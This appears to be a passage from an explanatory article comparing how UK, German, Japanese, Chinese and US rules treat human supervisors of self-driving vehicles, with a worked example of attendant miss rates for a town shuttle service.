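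The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assumes that vehicles authorised as self-driving do not need a person watching for errors. It defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if no individual is controlling it, or monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A shuttle that needs an attendant to catch its errors does not meet this definition. In 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

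The German Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, uses the title "technical supervisor" for two different jobs. In regular operation, the supervisor need not watch the vehicle continuously. The supervisor approves manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and can deactivate it. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and if it does so, the supervisor contacts the passengers. For test permits, the Act requires a technical supervisor on site to monitor the vehicle at all times, and only this job includes catching failures the vehicle does not signal.

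Japan has allowed driverless Level 4 services since April 2023, with a designated person supervising on board or remotely. That person checks that the monitoring equipment works and handles what follows when automated driving ends, for example after a crash. In the town of Eiheiji, one person remotely supervised three small shuttles that ran at up to 12 km/h. In October 2023, despite the low speed and remote supervision, one of the shuttles touched a parked bicycle that its software had failed to recognise. Nobody was hurt.

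In 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that allow one remote person to supervise at most three fully automated taxis and require someone on board automated city buses. Even with three vehicles, a monitor who looks at each picture in turn would miss a failure like the tail-lift more than half the time. The limit should keep waits short when a taxi signals for help, but it does not make the remote person a dependable safeguard against silent failures.

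US proposals from 2026 focus on remote assistance and on what happens after a vehicle gets into difficulty. On March 31, Senator Markey's office announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, data-link delays, and reporting. Markey (2026) also asked NHTSA to investigate the companies, while acknowledging that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. Such standards could reduce wrong answers from remote staff, but they would not require anyone to watch for failures that don't trigger a request for help.

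Another bill, introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin in July, addresses robotaxis that obstruct emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). It would require emergency hotlines, coordination protocols and ways to keep vehicles out of certain areas, Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports. Hotline staff can get a vehicle moved but will usually hear about the problem only after the vehicle has blocked someone.

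The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would let companies carry paying passengers during testing, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). It would also create a national database of crashes with outcomes such as deaths, injuries requiring transport to hospital, airbag deployment or towing. Most of the low-speed collisions that Tesla's monitors failed to prevent would probably not qualify, so the database would contain little evidence about missed interventions.

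NHTSA is also working on a national performance standard and has opened a process to update its guidance, including on remote assistance. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that regulators should know which actions a remote helper can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. This information would make wrong clearances easier to investigate. To learn about silent failures, regulators would also need records of vehicles that were not receiving remote help.

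### One shuttle service worked through

Three shuttles in a town, each running eight hours a day for 300 days a year at an average of 13 km/h, would together cover 93,600 km a year. Assuming an invented rate of one dangerous failure per 1,000 km, they would have about 94 such failures a year. If attendants missed 20 percent of them, also an invented figure, about 19 would go uncorrected.

The town adds an independent radar braking system that corrects 60 percent of the failures, leaving 37 a year for the attendants. These are harder to spot, so attendants miss 30 percent of them, or about 11. If attendants wear a stop button and the vehicles slow down near loading bays, the miss rate falls to 20 percent, or 7 to 8 failures a year. Without the radar, attendants would have to cut their misses from 20 to 8 percent of all failures to get the same result.

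The extra braking system also makes mistakes. If it stops a shuttle needlessly every 500 km, it causes 187 additional hard stops a year. If one in 100 of these makes a passenger fall, the town has about two more falls a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the prevented collisions would have been and on whether passengers can sit with seat belts on.

The measures also cover the hazards unevenly.

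| Hazard | Measures that help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a tail-lift | Independent braking; lower speed; stop button within reach | A thin edge that both systems miss while the attendant expects the shuttle to stop |
| A truck reverses towards a stopped shuttle | Controller in hand; horn within reach | No free space behind the shuttle |
| A cyclist approaches from behind as the shuttle pulls out | Sensors facing backwards; practice in looking back | An attendant who gives clearance out of habit |
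| The shuttle brakes hard without need | Seat belts; lower speed; fewer false detections | Standing passengers; extra stops by the independent system |
| The attendant drives round a parked van | Obstacle detection kept on; a low speed limit in manual mode | Contact in a space too tight for the sensors to be useful |
| A remote helper wrongly clears a junction | A second person's confirmation; the vehicle checks the road again | A poor camera view that misleads both people |

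Breaks and sleepiness checks are not in the table because they may help a little with every hazard that depends on the attendant. They are cheap enough to adopt without proof that they work, but the town should not assume in its safety case that they reduce misses by any particular amount.

The town might later want to replace the attendants with one remote person who answers requests. No one would then correct the 37 failures a year that the radar does not correct, because a shuttle does not send a request when it has not detected a failure. Before making that change, the town would need software that fails far less often, or an independent system that catches far more of the failures.
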